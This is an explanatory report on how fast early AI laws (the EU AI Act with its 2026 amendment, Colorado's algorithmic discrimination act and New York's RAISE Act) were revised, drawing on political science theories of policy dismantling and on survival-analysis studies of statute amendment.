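# How quickly AI safety laws are revised, and which provisions survive

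## How a law can be revised, and how to measure it

In 2026, legislatures changed three of the first broad laws on artificial intelligence (AI). The European Union amended the AI Act, its general AI law from 2024, and moved the start of the heaviest duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Colorado repealed and replaced its 2024 act on discrimination by AI systems before any of the act's duties applied. New York rewrote the RAISE Act, its law on the developers of the most heavily trained AI models, 98 days after the governor signed it.

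Whether AI safety laws are revised quickly, and which provisions survive, depends on what counts as a change and when the count starts. Here, "revision" means any legal change to a rule after its adoption, including one that strengthens or merely clarifies it.

### The forms a change can take

A hypothetical law might require every developer, from 1 January 2027, to test an AI system for dangerous faults before selling it. Lawmakers and officials could change this requirement in at least seven ways.

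| Form of change | The duty afterwards |
|---|---|
| Delay | The same test, but only from 1 January 2028 |
| Narrowing | The same test, but only for systems that hospitals use |
| Softening | Developers must make reasonable efforts to test |
| Repeal and replacement | No test; developers must tell buyers whether they ran one |
| Addition | The same test, and another one every year after the sale |
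| Secondary rules | The statute stays as it was; an agency decides that a two-page self-check counts as a test |
| Non-enforcement | The statute stays as it was; the attorney general brings no cases |

Colorado provides a clean example of delay. In August 2025, its legislature passed a short act to postpone the requirements of its 2024 act. The one-sentence summary in *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025), from the bill-tracking service Plural, gives the new start date as 30 June 2026. The earlier date was 1 February.

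A delay can have lasting effects, even though it looks like the mildest form of revision. Like many product laws, the AI Act exempts products already on sale when a duty starts. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the AI Omnibus, explains how the exemption works. If at least one unit of a heavily regulated system lawfully reached the market before the start date, the provider may keep selling that type and model without new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) The AI Omnibus delayed the start date for many of these systems by sixteen months. Systems launched during those months also qualify for the exemption, so some may never have to meet the new obligations.

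One amending law can also combine several forms of revision. The AI Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component, softened a duty to ensure that staff understand AI into a duty to support their learning, and added a ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Tracking individual provisions is usually better than judging whether a whole law "got weaker", because a single judgment hides these differences.

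A repeal does not always remove a law's provisions, because legislatures sometimes use it as a way to draft amendments. New York's amending bill, on the New York State Senate's website, repeals the whole article that contained the RAISE Act and adds a new article with the same number. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) found that the new article preserves several important provisions of the earlier text, although none would count as surviving if the repeal were taken literally. Telling a real repeal from an amendment drafted this way requires reading the duties themselves.

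Non-enforcement can have as large an effect as repeal, though it changes no text and is not strictly a revision. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block Colorado's 2024 act. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026), the state's attorney general told the court that he did not intend to enforce the act, or any replacement, until he had finished writing rules under it. The US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) then barred him from even investigating violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The pause has no fixed end, because xAI need not file that request until 28 days after the rules are final. It also covers any replacement that the legislature enacted in the same session. The attorney general's decision was enough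 to suspend the whole act because he had the exclusive power to enforce it, under the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

### Three dates, and many possible clocks

Adoption is when the lawmakers' decision becomes final. Entry into force is the day the text becomes part of the law. The date of application is the day from which people must comply, and it can come years later. Article 113 of the AI Act, reproduced as amended in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, sets different application dates for different provisions. The act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its first prohibitions applied from February 2025, its rules for general-purpose models from August 2025, and the general date of application was 2 August 2026.

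American usage blurs the distinction. The Colorado legislature's page says the 2024 act became "effective" on 17 May 2024, the day the governor signed it, although no firm had to do anything under it before 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) described the same law as set to take effect on 30 June 2026. Both dates are correct, because the first is when the act became law and the second is when firms were due to start complying.

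Even the date of adoption can be defined in several ways. Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, places the adoption of the AI Act in spring 2024, when the two lawmaking bodies voted. European Sources Online's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2024) gives 13 June, the day of signature, and also lists the other steps. The AI Act's age when the AI Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 therefore depends on which step one counts from.

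| Starting point | Date | Days until the AI Omnibus was in force |
|---|---|---|
| Vote of the European Parliament | 13 March 2024 | 866 |
| Vote of the Council | 21 May 2024 | 797 |
| Signature | 13 June 2024 | 774 |
| Publication | 12 July 2024 | 745 |
| Entry into force | 1 August 2024 | 725 |
| First prohibitions apply | 2 February 2025 | 540 |
| General date of application | 2 August 2026 | −6 |

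Dates are safest when they come from the legal text, because official summaries can introduce errors. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from its research service, dates the adoption of the AI Omnibus to 29 May 2026, but the regulation itself records a Parliament vote on 16 June and a Council decision on 29 June.

Signature is the most convenient starting point for comparison, since EU regulations and most American state laws are signed. Time to revision is then the number of days from signature to the first change in force. It is 774 days for the AI Act and 557 for Colorado, where the 2025 delay took effect on 25 November 2025, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025). New York's figure of 98 days runs from the signing of the original act to the signing of the amendment. The amended act takes effect only on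 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), which makes New York's time to revision 378 days by this measure.

The time from a law's adoption to its revision measures how long the political bargain held. The time from application to revision measures how long anybody lived under a duty before it changed. For most of the duties in the EU and Colorado laws, this second figure is negative. The AI Omnibus arrived six days before the general date of application, and Colorado's delay took effect 68 days before the original deadline. A law with a long lead time can therefore look fairly durable by the first measure even though it was revised before it applied. When lawmakers allow two years for preparation, the law can be reconsidered during that time, with no experience of the duty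 in operation to weigh against the complaints.

### Who can change what

An EU regulation is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States", so national parliaments do not need to copy it into their own law. To amend one, the European Commission, the EU's executive, must propose another regulation, and the Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, must agree on the same text. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records one such step for the AI Omnibus. For non-essential details, the Commission can use a shorter procedure and write a delegated act, which becomes law unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. Either body can also revoke the Commission's power to write such acts.

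A US state statute changes when both houses of the legislature pass a new bill and the governor signs it, or when the legislature overrides a veto. New York governors often sign a bill on condition that the legislature will promptly amend it through a second bill, called a chapter amendment. *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023), by the watchdog group Reinvent Albany, puts the usual interval at a few months at most, and the group knew of no chapter amendment that had been stopped or vetoed. The RAISE Act was amended this way. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates the legislature's passage of the original bill to June 2025, the governor's signature to 19 December and the introduction of the amendment to 6 January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul had already struck the deal when she signed. The 98 days therefore measure how long the state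 took to put an existing agreement into law, and they are weak evidence that the legislature changed its mind.

An agency rule is a binding rule that a regulator or other official writes under a power granted by statute. The agency can amend the rule without a new statute, normally after publishing a draft and taking comments, but it must stay within that power. Agency rules will contain much of the substance of the American AI laws. New York gave its Department of Financial Services broad authority to make rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), which replaces the 2024 act, requires the attorney general to adopt rules on what firms must tell people after an unfavourable decision.

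An executive order is an instruction from a president or governor to the officials below them. The next holder of the office can revoke it with a signature. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and a president's order cannot by itself cancel a state law. In the Colorado case, the federal government still had to go to court, and the Justice Department joined xAI's suit. The National Law Review (2026) describes this as the first federal move to invalidate a state AI law under a presidential order of December 2025. Congress, however, can displace state law by passing a federal statute, which is called preemption.

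### The provisions to follow

AI laws consist of separate provisions, and nine kinds recur. A prohibition forbids a practice outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices in the EU, including social scoring and scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. A duty of care sets a standard of conduct and lets the firm decide how to meet it. Colorado's 2024 act required developers and deployers (firms that use a system) to take reasonable care to protect consumers from discrimination by algorithms.

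Several other kinds of provision require firms to produce information. An impact assessment is a firm's documented study of the harms that a system it builds or uses may cause. A published safety framework explains how a developer plans to identify and control severe risks. Firms send incident reports to an authority after something has gone wrong, and New York's law requires them within 72 hours, according to MultiState. Notices tell individuals that they are dealing with an AI system, or what part one played in a decision about them.

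In an outside audit, someone the firm does not employ does the checking. This tends to cost more than a document the firm writes itself, and it is harder to satisfy with paperwork alone. Earlier drafts of the RAISE Act required such an audit, but the final version does not, according to MultiState.

Penalties and private rights to sue determine how much a breach costs a firm and who can make it pay. A private right lets an injured person sue without waiting for an official to act. Colorado's replacement law creates no new private right to sue. If the 2024 act had contained one, an order against the attorney general alone would not have stopped private lawsuits.

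These provisions also depend on one another. Under Colorado's 2024 act, a deployer that completed an impact assessment and the other listed steps was legally presumed to have used reasonable care. If the legislature had removed only the assessment, the wording of the duty of care would have stayed the same, but firms would have been less certain how to meet it, and the attorney general would have had fewer documents to check whether they had.

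### Which systems a law reaches

A duty also changes when the class of things it covers changes. The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, and a system can fall into that class in two ways. It can be a product that EU product law already regulates, or a safety component of one, such as AI in robot-assisted surgery. Or it can serve one of the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or judging credit. Colorado's 2024 act used the same term for systems that make important decisions about consumers or are a substantial factor in them. Both laws classify systems by use rather than capability, so even a simple program that ranks job applicants can be high-risk.

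General-purpose models do not fit this scheme well. These models, such as the large language models of OpenAI, Google and Mistral, can perform many different tasks, and other firms build them into their own products. Since nobody can list all their uses in advance, lawmakers base their rules on the model itself. New York and California regulate frontier models, which they define as models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations (roughly, single additions or multiplications). Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach this compute threshold after about 116 days of running without pause.

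A legislature can easily narrow a law by raising its compute threshold, and the change is easy to overlook. If the figure rose to 10^27, every duty would read as before, but fewer developers would have to meet it. If the threshold stays fixed, the law covers more developers as computing gets cheaper, even though its text has not changed. New York's original version had a second test, training costs above $100 million. The amount of computing needed to reach a dollar limit rises each year, because the same money buys more of it.

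### Two meanings of survival

A provision can survive in the text of a law without surviving in practice, and vice versa. Colorado's duty of care was in the statute for 727 days, from May 2024 to May 2026, but no firm had to comply with it during that time.

A duty can also move from one law to another. The AI Omnibus removed machinery from the products directly subject to the AI Act's high-risk duties, but ordered the Commission to write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2028. Comparing the AI Act before and after this change would show a loss, even though the duty may reappear largely intact in the machinery law.

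It is easier to establish whether a provision survives in the text than whether it survives in practice. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the whole act with additions in green and deletions in red, so anyone can check what changed. Survival in practice requires other evidence, such as investigations opened, fines paid, reports filed, auditors approved and technical standards published. Little of this evidence exists yet for most of the EU's high-risk duties. In October 2026, the European Parliament's timeline listed one standard as finished and the rest as still in development, and the first of the duties will not apply until December 2027.

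## Theories of why new laws are weakened, kept or strengthened

Political scientists have studied for decades what happens to other laws after they pass, and their theories lead to conflicting predictions about AI rules. Suppose, for example, that a legislature requires an annual impact assessment from every firm that uses AI to sort job applications, starting two years after the law passes.

### Who pays and who benefits

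The American political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in the 1970s that the politics of a rule depends on whether its costs fall on a few people or many, and whether its benefits do, which gives four combinations. A subsidy for one industry helps a few at the expense of many, and *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* labels this "client politics". The hiring assessment has the opposite pattern, "entrepreneurial politics", because a limited number of firms bear the costs and millions of applicants each gain a little.

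In a hypothetical case, 2,000 firms each spend $50,000 a year on assessments, for a total cost of $100 million, and 30 million applicants each gain $5 from fairer treatment, for a total benefit of $150 million. The rule is worth having, but each firm has enough at stake to lobby, while an applicant has little reason even to read about the bill.

*Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) sets out Wilson's explanation of how such rules pass. A dramatic event or a skilled leader turns the problem into a public issue, and the sponsors draw their support from its moral appeal, so they have little reason to compromise. In the 1960s, for example, Congress passed car safety laws over the objections of well-organised businesses. Amending a law is different because people soon take most new government powers for granted and argue less about whether the rule should exist. But firms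 still pay every year, so Wilson's premises suggest that they will win relief once the public has lost interest.

Gustavsson objected that the classification depends on the starting point. The assessment burdens a few firms compared with having no rule, while repeal benefits those same firms at the expense of many applicants compared with the current law. The label is therefore uncertain, but the prediction still holds because the firms have the concentrated stake either way.

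A more serious problem for Wilson's theory is that large groups sometimes do organise even when each member has little at stake. Gravey and Jordan's *Policy dismantling at EU level* describes the European Commission's review of two nature protection laws, the Birds and Habitats Directives. More than 500,000 people sided with environmental groups in the consultation, and the Commission kept both laws in December 2016. In Wilson's defence, Gravey and Jordan found no other case in the nearly 25 years they studied in which such opposition stopped a planned cut. Bird protection also has large membership groups behind it, and a similar campaign for an annual form seems unlikely.

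### Whether a law creates its own defenders

Eric Patashnik, another American political scientist, asked why some praised reforms last while others erode. According to Princeton University Press's page for his 2008 book, *Reforms at Risk*, lasting reforms destroy the old network of interests around a policy and change the politics that follow. The argument assumes that people defend a law if they would lose something by its removal, either because it has already brought them benefits or because they have made investments that are costly to reverse.

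*The Struggle to Remake Politics*, by Patashnik and Zelizer, uses two American reforms to show why some laws last and others are undone. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also abolished the agency that had shielded them from competition. Airlines rebuilt their businesses, and those that could not adapt merged or failed, so few firms had reason to want the old system back. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many loopholes but did not change how Congress passes tax bills, and the loopholes returned.

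On this theory, the hiring assessment is most vulnerable during its two-year wait, when no applicant has benefited and few firms have invested. It should become less vulnerable once in use, but perhaps not by much. Patashnik and Zelizer distinguish spending on compliance from real reorganisation. American banks spent heavily to comply with the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, and still seemed to want it diluted. A firm that stops writing annual assessments saves money immediately. The most dependable defenders of the assessment may be the consultants who sell it, and there will be more of them if the law requires an outside assessor.

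Critics point out that researchers in this field have tended to pick laws that visibly built support. This makes it hard to predict which laws will survive, even if it is easy to explain afterwards why Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, did. Patashnik and Zelizer accept the criticism and also study failures. Model Cities, a 1960s programme meant to concentrate money on a dozen poor cities, was spread across 227 congressional districts with no increase in total funding. No recipient got enough money to fight for the programme, and it disappeared within a few years.

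Legislators may also repair a law that has no defenders. The US Social Security Act of 1935 scheduled payroll taxes to start in 1937 but pensions to start only in 1942, which made it less popular. In 1939 a Democratic Congress moved the start of pensions forward to 1940 and made them more generous. The long wait made early revision likely, but whether the revision strengthened or weakened the law depended on which party held power.

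### Quiet ways to weaken a law

"Policy dismantling" is the cutting, reduction or removal of an existing policy. Michael Bauer and Christoph Knill assume that politicians want to be re-elected and therefore care about who notices a cut as well as about the cut itself. Their theory distinguishes four strategies. For a legal duty to assess AI hiring tools, active dismantling means that politicians repeal the duty and take credit for cutting red tape. In symbolic dismantling, they announce a cut and commission a report but leave the duty unchanged. In arena shifting, they move the duty to another level of government, which may require less. In dismantling by default, they never update the assessment form, so it misses more and more of the harm as the technology changes.

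Delay is an effective way to weaken a law without drawing attention, because no applicant loses a protection that was already in use. Officials can also change a law's effect after legislators pass it. *Many faces of dismantling* (Pollex and Lenschow, 2019) examines how non-legislative acts hide such changes in EU environmental policy. The theory therefore predicts that popular duties will keep their wording while lawmakers and officials postpone dates, narrow coverage and relax technical details.

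Public demands for cuts are a poor guide to what changes. In *Does the European Union have a reverse gear?*, Gravey and Jordan (2016) tracked 47 reforms, up to 2014, of 19 EU environmental laws that governments or the Commission had openly targeted for cuts. They compared the old and new texts to see whether each instrument, such as a pollution limit or a reporting duty, had expanded, stayed the same or shrunk. Sixteen of the laws had some cuts, but cuts were the rarest kind of change. The highest rate of cuts was 12%, for instruments that legislators removed or replaced with another type. That rate was 6% in the 18 reforms that did not follow open calls for cuts.

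Individual laws vary widely around the average. The 2006 Bathing Water Directive dropped 26 instruments, added 10 and kept six. The directive on environmental impact assessment, the one most similar to the hiring duty, was weakened on two of the study's six measures but remained in force. The study covers only legislation, so it would miss cuts made through weak enforcement. It also gives a minor reporting duty the same weight as a major one.

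The theory can be tested even if its supporters say that the cuts to a surviving duty are hidden, because hidden cuts leave records, such as amended dates, new guidance, smaller budgets and fewer investigations. If none of these appear, the duty has probably not been cut.

In their study of strategies, Gravey and Jordan also tried to explain why so few cuts happened. Many of the attempts in the 1990s were symbolic. Later ones were more serious, but their supporters could not build a large enough coalition. They also found that the Commission had moved from resisting cuts to promoting them, which left the greener governments and the European Parliament as the main opponents. The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, so the low rate of cuts to environmental laws may understate the risk to AI rules.

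### How many players must agree

A veto player is a person or body that must agree before the law can change. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) argues that change becomes less likely as veto players become more numerous, further apart in their views and more united internally. Its only assumption about motives is that each player accepts a change only if it prefers the result to the current law.

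The assessment's strictness can be scored from 0 (no assessment) to 10 (an outside audit before every software update). Suppose the current law is at 6, and the Commission would prefer 3, the Council 4 and the Parliament 7. If each accepts only changes that bring the law closer to its ideal, the Commission will accept anything between 0 and 6, the Council anything between 2 and 6, and the Parliament anything between 6 and 8. No change satisfies all three, so the law stays at 6. If an election moves the Parliament's ideal to 5, it will accept anything between 4 and 6. The other two also accept everything in that range, so the law could be weakened by up to two points, to 4.

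A fourth player with an ideal of 4.5 would make no difference, because it would accept every change the other three accept. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, calls this absorption, meaning that a player whose position lies among those of the others adds no obstacle. The article also gives a European example of removing vetoes. In 1987 the member states agreed to let qualified majorities decide in the Council, where single governments had been able to block proposals. Within five years they had passed hundreds of measures and completed the single market.

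The AI Act looks like a counterexample because the EU amended it in little more than two years despite having many veto players. The theory can explain this if all the players had come to want a change in the same direction, since their number then hardly matters. But researchers can test that explanation only if they measure the players' positions before the vote rather than inferring them from the result. A fair test also needs data on failed attempts, which histories of amended laws leave out. Djankov, Glaeser and Shleifer (2026), in *How Reform Happens*, assembled records of 3,590 successful and failed regulatory reforms in 189 countries.

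A duty that has been enacted but has not yet started is already part of current law, so it will start unless all the veto players, whose consent is needed to change the law, agree to stop it. They may still be able to agree on a later start date. If the technical standards for a required assessment are unfinished, even supporters of the assessment may prefer a delay to a duty that firms cannot perform properly.

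### What disasters change

Thomas Birkland's focusing-event account, developed in *After Disaster* (1997), explains why laws are sometimes strengthened, whereas the theories above mostly explain why they are weakened or kept. Legislators can attend to only a few problems at once, and a sudden, visible disaster moves one problem to the top of their agenda. It also lets the public identify particular people a rule would protect, which makes the rule harder to oppose. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress ended years of deadlock by passing the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

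One prediction is that lawmakers tighten rules soon after a disaster, in the provisions that seem relevant to it. If reporters found that a hiring system had rejected thousands of disabled applicants, lawmakers might require firms to publish their assessments of such systems. A cyberattack using a frontier model would probably leave the rules on hiring assessments unchanged, but might lead to stricter rules on testing and incident reports.

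But shocks can also loosen rules. Danish voters rejected the EU's Maastricht Treaty in 1992, and French and Dutch voters rejected the proposed EU constitution in 2005. Gravey and Jordan found that the British government used both occasions to push for cuts in EU law. Defenders of the account can reply that it covers only events in which the regulated activity hurts people, which these votes were not. Even after such an event, the effect may fade. Patashnik and Zelizer expected Dodd-Frank's origin in a crisis to become a weakness, because opponents could later argue that the emergency was over.

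### Early revision as correction

Weakening a duty may also correct a mistake, although all of these accounts treat it as a loss for somebody. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, firms and users depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge concluded that decisions about new technology should be easy to reverse.

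If lawmakers must act before they understand a technology, some of their rules will be wrong, and good lawmakers will revise them early. Suppose a law requires annual assessments of hiring software, and after two years the results show that most failures follow software updates. The legislature could instead require an assessment after each major update, which would mean less work for firms that rarely update their software and more for the others.

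Any weakening of a law can be mistaken for a correction based on experience. Three checks help to tell the two apart: whether new evidence arrived between adoption and revision, whether the change responds to that evidence, and whether lawmakers strengthened some provisions as well as weakening others. A revision made before a duty applies is less likely to pass these checks, but it can still be a correction if the technology has changed or if preparing for the duty has revealed a fault in the text.

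While lawmakers wait for evidence, firms put more systems into use, and some of those may stay exempt afterwards. Collingridge's argument is therefore a reason to start with a duty that is easy to change rather than wait for complete evidence.

### Rival predictions

The theories differ most clearly on what happens once the hiring assessment starts. Patashnik's theory implies that it should become more likely to survive as people begin to depend on it, while Collingridge's argument implies that using it should expose its faults and lead to more changes.

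| Theory | Which provisions fall first | Are duties already in application safer? |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated costs (Wilson) | Duties that cost a few firms a lot and help each member of the public a little, such as assessments and audits | Not much; firms keep paying and keep asking for relief |
| Defenders (Patashnik) | Duties that nobody has invested in or earns money from | Yes, if firms have reorganised or assessors depend on the work |
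| Dismantling (Bauer and Knill) | Start dates, coverage and technical details, before the headline duties | Yes, from open repeal; less so from weak enforcement |
| Veto players (Tsebelis) | Only provisions that every veto player wants to change in the same direction | No, unless a looming start date makes everyone prefer a delay |
| Focusing events (Birkland) | Duties unrelated to any recent disaster | Only if a disaster has shown why they matter |
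| Correction (Collingridge) | Duties based on guesses that turned out to be wrong | No; use produces the evidence for changing them |

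## Statistical studies of how long statutes last unamended

Only some theories of revision imply that laws become less likely to be revised as they age. Researchers can test this by following many statutes from enactment and recording when each one first changes. Epidemiologists use the same method, called survival analysis, to study how long patients survive an illness and what difference a drug or operation makes, according to *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015), an article on the politics website LegBranch.

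### Hazard rates and censoring

The hazard rate is the probability that a law is amended in a given period if it has not been amended before. If 100 laws go three years without amendment and legislatures amend 20 of them over the next year, the hazard rate for the fourth year is 20%. The calculation excludes laws amended earlier, because they can no longer have a first amendment.

When a study ends, some of its laws have not yet been amended. If a law has gone three years without amendment by then, the researcher knows that it lasted at least three years, but not how long it will last. Statisticians call such lifetimes censored. Leaving these laws out would underestimate how long laws go unamended, while treating them as permanent would overestimate it.

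Suppose a researcher follows ten statutes, signed in different years, until the end of 2025. Legislatures amend one in its first year, two in their second, one in its third and one in its fourth. Of the five still unamended when the study ends, one is two years old, two are three years old and two are five years old.

| Year after signature | Unamended statutes under observation | First amendments | Hazard rate | Estimated share still unamended at year's end |
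|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 22% | 70% |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 17% | 58% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 33% | 39% |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 0% | 39% |

The number under observation falls from nine to six after the second year because legislatures amended two statutes and another was only two years old. The last column gives the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which multiplies the shares that survived each year: 9/10 × 7/9 × 5/6 × 2/3 is about 0.39. By this estimate, legislatures would amend 61% of such statutes within five years, although they have amended only half of these ten so far. The later rows depend on two or three statutes, so one more amendment would change them a lot.

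Correcting for censoring can overturn a finding. Carpenter reanalysed part of an older dataset on US government agencies with this correction and concluded that older agencies are not necessarily at greater risk of abolition, according to Lewis (2002) in *Confronting the Myth of Agency Immortality*.

### The age at which laws change

*Can impact assessments tame legislative drift?* (Brenner and Fazekas, 2021) offers the best comparison for the AI laws. It tracks 2,660 primary laws enacted in France, Hungary, Italy and the United Kingdom between 2006 and 2012, month by month, from publication to the first modification or to December 2012. It apparently counts modifications of any size. Parliaments changed 591 of the laws, or 22%. In every country the risk of modification was highest in the first 20 to 30 months and then fell steeply. British acts had more than twice the monthly risk of the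 others.

The 591 first modifications occurred over 90,780 monthly observations, an average hazard of 0.65% a month. If the hazard were constant, the share of laws changed within 24 months would be 1 − (1 − 0.0065)^24, or roughly 15%, which can serve as a rough base rate. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since the risk is concentrated in the early months, and it is certainly higher in Britain. But no country's smoothed curve rises above 2.5% a month, and even if that rate lasted two years, only 46% of laws would be changed.

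American research points to a later peak. The political scientist Jordan Ragusa searched for formal repeals of provisions in a standard list of landmark laws that Congress enacted between 1951 and 2006. LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”* (2010) reports his finding that the hazard of repeal rose for about five Congresses, or ten years, and then declined for the rest of a law's life.

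Brenner and Fazekas concluded that laws in their four countries become stable sooner than American ones, but their study and Ragusa's measured different things. Ragusa counted only repeals in famous laws, while Brenner and Fazekas counted modifications to all laws. None of the laws they studied was more than seven years old, so their data could not have shown a peak at ten years.

A falling hazard also does not prove that individual laws become more secure. Suppose that 50 of 100 laws are fragile, with a 50% chance of amendment each year, and the other 50 are sturdy, with a 10% chance. In the first year, legislatures amend 30 laws, leaving 25 fragile and 45 sturdy ones. The hazard then falls to 24% in the second year and 19% in the third because fragile laws make up a smaller share of those remaining, even though each law's chance of amendment stays the same.

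A similar effect may explain the European pattern. When Brenner and Fazekas counted every modification, not just the first, the risk stayed largely flat as laws aged. Their results give little support to the idea that a law gathers defenders once it is in use. Ragusa's finding that the risk of repeal rose during a law's first ten years is more informative, because the loss of fragile laws can only lower that risk. At least some landmark laws must have become easier to repeal during that decade, perhaps because their opponents needed several elections to win enough power.

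### Who was in power, then and later

Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied amendments to significant American laws, including both those that strengthened the original law and those that weakened it. Laws written by diverse coalitions were less durable than laws written by strong, unified ones. According to a summary of their later project in Grantome, a database of research grants, laws passed under divided government, when different parties control the presidency and at least one house of Congress, are amended sooner.

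Ragusa's apparently contradictory finding, that divided government at enactment makes laws more durable, concerns repeal, and the advantage appeared only when he observed laws for long enough. Brenner and Fazekas read the American literature as showing that unified government protects a law in its first few years but makes it more vulnerable later. If so, a compromise law passed under divided government is at a disadvantage in its first few years, the age the first AI laws have now reached.

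In the European data, however, a larger seat share for the largest governing party was associated with earlier amendment. In three of the four models that included seat share, each extra percentage point went with a 4% to 6% higher hazard of first modification. Italy and the United Kingdom accounted for most of the effect. One likely reason is that a strong government in a parliamentary system can easily amend its own laws, whereas American parties seldom control every veto for long.

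Findings are more consistent on what happens when power changes hands. Borghetto and Mäder (2014), in *EU law revisions and legislative drift*, traced the revision histories of 158 major EU acts from 1958 to 2003. They found that major revisions became more likely as the preferences of the EU's decision-makers shifted. Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) examined American federal programmes, which can end or shrink without repeal of the statute behind them. According to Brenner and Fazekas, the 2010 study found that changes in the government's partisan ideology raised the risk of modification, while changes in its strength did not. The study also found that a good economy helped programmes last.

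Large repeals are rare and come in bursts. In *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, Ragusa and Birkhead analysed 89 major repeals by Congress between 1877 and 2012, about two every three years. LegBranch reports that repeals peaked when the majority party was ideologically united and had just returned from a long period in the minority. Ragusa observes in *Undoing Past Policies* that a newly elected majority usually has a list of laws it wants to undo. Few majorities, however, meet both conditions.

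How a government prepares a bill may also affect how soon the resulting law is modified. Brenner and Fazekas mainly examined impact assessments, meaning formal studies of a bill's expected costs and benefits rather than the assessments that AI laws require of firms. They estimated that laws with such a study behind them had a 32% to 42% lower risk of a first modification than otherwise similar laws of the same age (a hazard ratio of 0.58 to 0.68). Governments did not choose at random which bills to study, and may have chosen bills that were already better prepared. Brenner and Fazekas do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

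Longer statutes, by contrast, tended to be amended sooner, with each additional thousand words associated with a 0.8% higher hazard of amendment. The effect is small for a statute of ordinary length, but if it holds for very long texts, a law 80,000 words longer than another would face about 1.9 times the hazard. Long laws such as the AI Act have more text that can prove faulty and more groups with a reason to object.

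Ragusa forecast a high chance that Congress would repeal at least one provision of the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, largely because he assumed that the law had 1,300 provisions. He estimated a 52% chance of this in the next Congress if Republicans won only the House of Representatives, and 59% if they won both chambers. For the Congress after that, he estimated 69% if Republicans fully controlled the government. One provision required businesses to file tax forms for vendors who sold them more than $600 of goods, and Democrats were already discussing its repeal. The model would have counted dropping that requirement as a repeal, just as it would have counted abolishing the whole law.

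### Counts of amendments

Amendment looks routine in simple counts. *The Amended Statute* (Cross, 2025) reports nearly half a million amendments to American federal laws since the country's founding, based on more than 700 searches of the official record of those laws. There were none through the 1830s, but Congress now makes more than 8,000 a year, and a single statute can contain thousands of them. At that scale, it is not remarkable in itself for a law to be first amended within two years, because many amendments change only a date, a cross-reference or the name of an office.

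The largest dataset on EU law comes from Fjelstul's *The evolution of European Union law* (2019) and covers 1951 to 2015. It contains over 365,000 documents, including court cases and national measures, and more than 900,000 connections between them. Van Hal's student thesis, *Investigating drivers of the EU rule stock*, cites Fjelstul's count of 52,260 acts that amend an earlier one. That count cannot be converted into a survival rate, because fifty amending acts could each change a different law or all change the same one.

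Van Hal also describes an attempt to record the direction of change in EU law by coding additions as growth, repeals as reduction and replacements as neutral. These codes can mislead because a replacement may delete half the duties in a clause and an addition may create an exemption. Van Hal's alternative is to count the sentences that impose an obligation, which software can find by looking for an actor followed by "shall" or "must". Applied to the AI Omnibus, this method should detect the new ban on sexual images. It would miss the delay to the high-risk duties, because the wording of a provider's duty is the same whether it applies in 2026 or 2027.

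A statute can be amended often while its underlying policy stays largely the same. *How long do policy changes matter?* summarises a study of more than 800 state policies that American voters decided in close referendums since 1900. The study compared policies that narrowly passed with policies that narrowly failed, on the reasoning that luck explains much of the difference between outcomes near 50%. Passing raised the chance that a policy was in operation 20, 40 or even 100 years later by over 40 percentage points. State legislatures may have rewritten many of these laws in the meantime. Policies that reach a referendum are probably simpler and better known than a duty to document an AI system, so the result may not apply to technical rules.

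### The AI laws beside these rates

Nobody appears to have published a duration study of AI or digital statutes, so this section has to rely on the older research. Only some of the intervals for the three AI laws are comparable to those it measured.

| Interval | Length | Closest measure in the studies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: publication to AI Omnibus in force | 745 days (24 months) | First modification; a good match |
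| AI Act: publication to the Commission's proposal to amend it | 16 months | None; the studies count changes, not proposals |
| Colorado: signature to delay in force | 557 days (18 months) | First modification; a good match |
| Colorado: signature to repeal | 727 days (24 months) | Ragusa's repeals; a loose match, since those were federal landmarks |
| New York: signature to signed amendment | 98 days (3 months) | First modification, but in form only |

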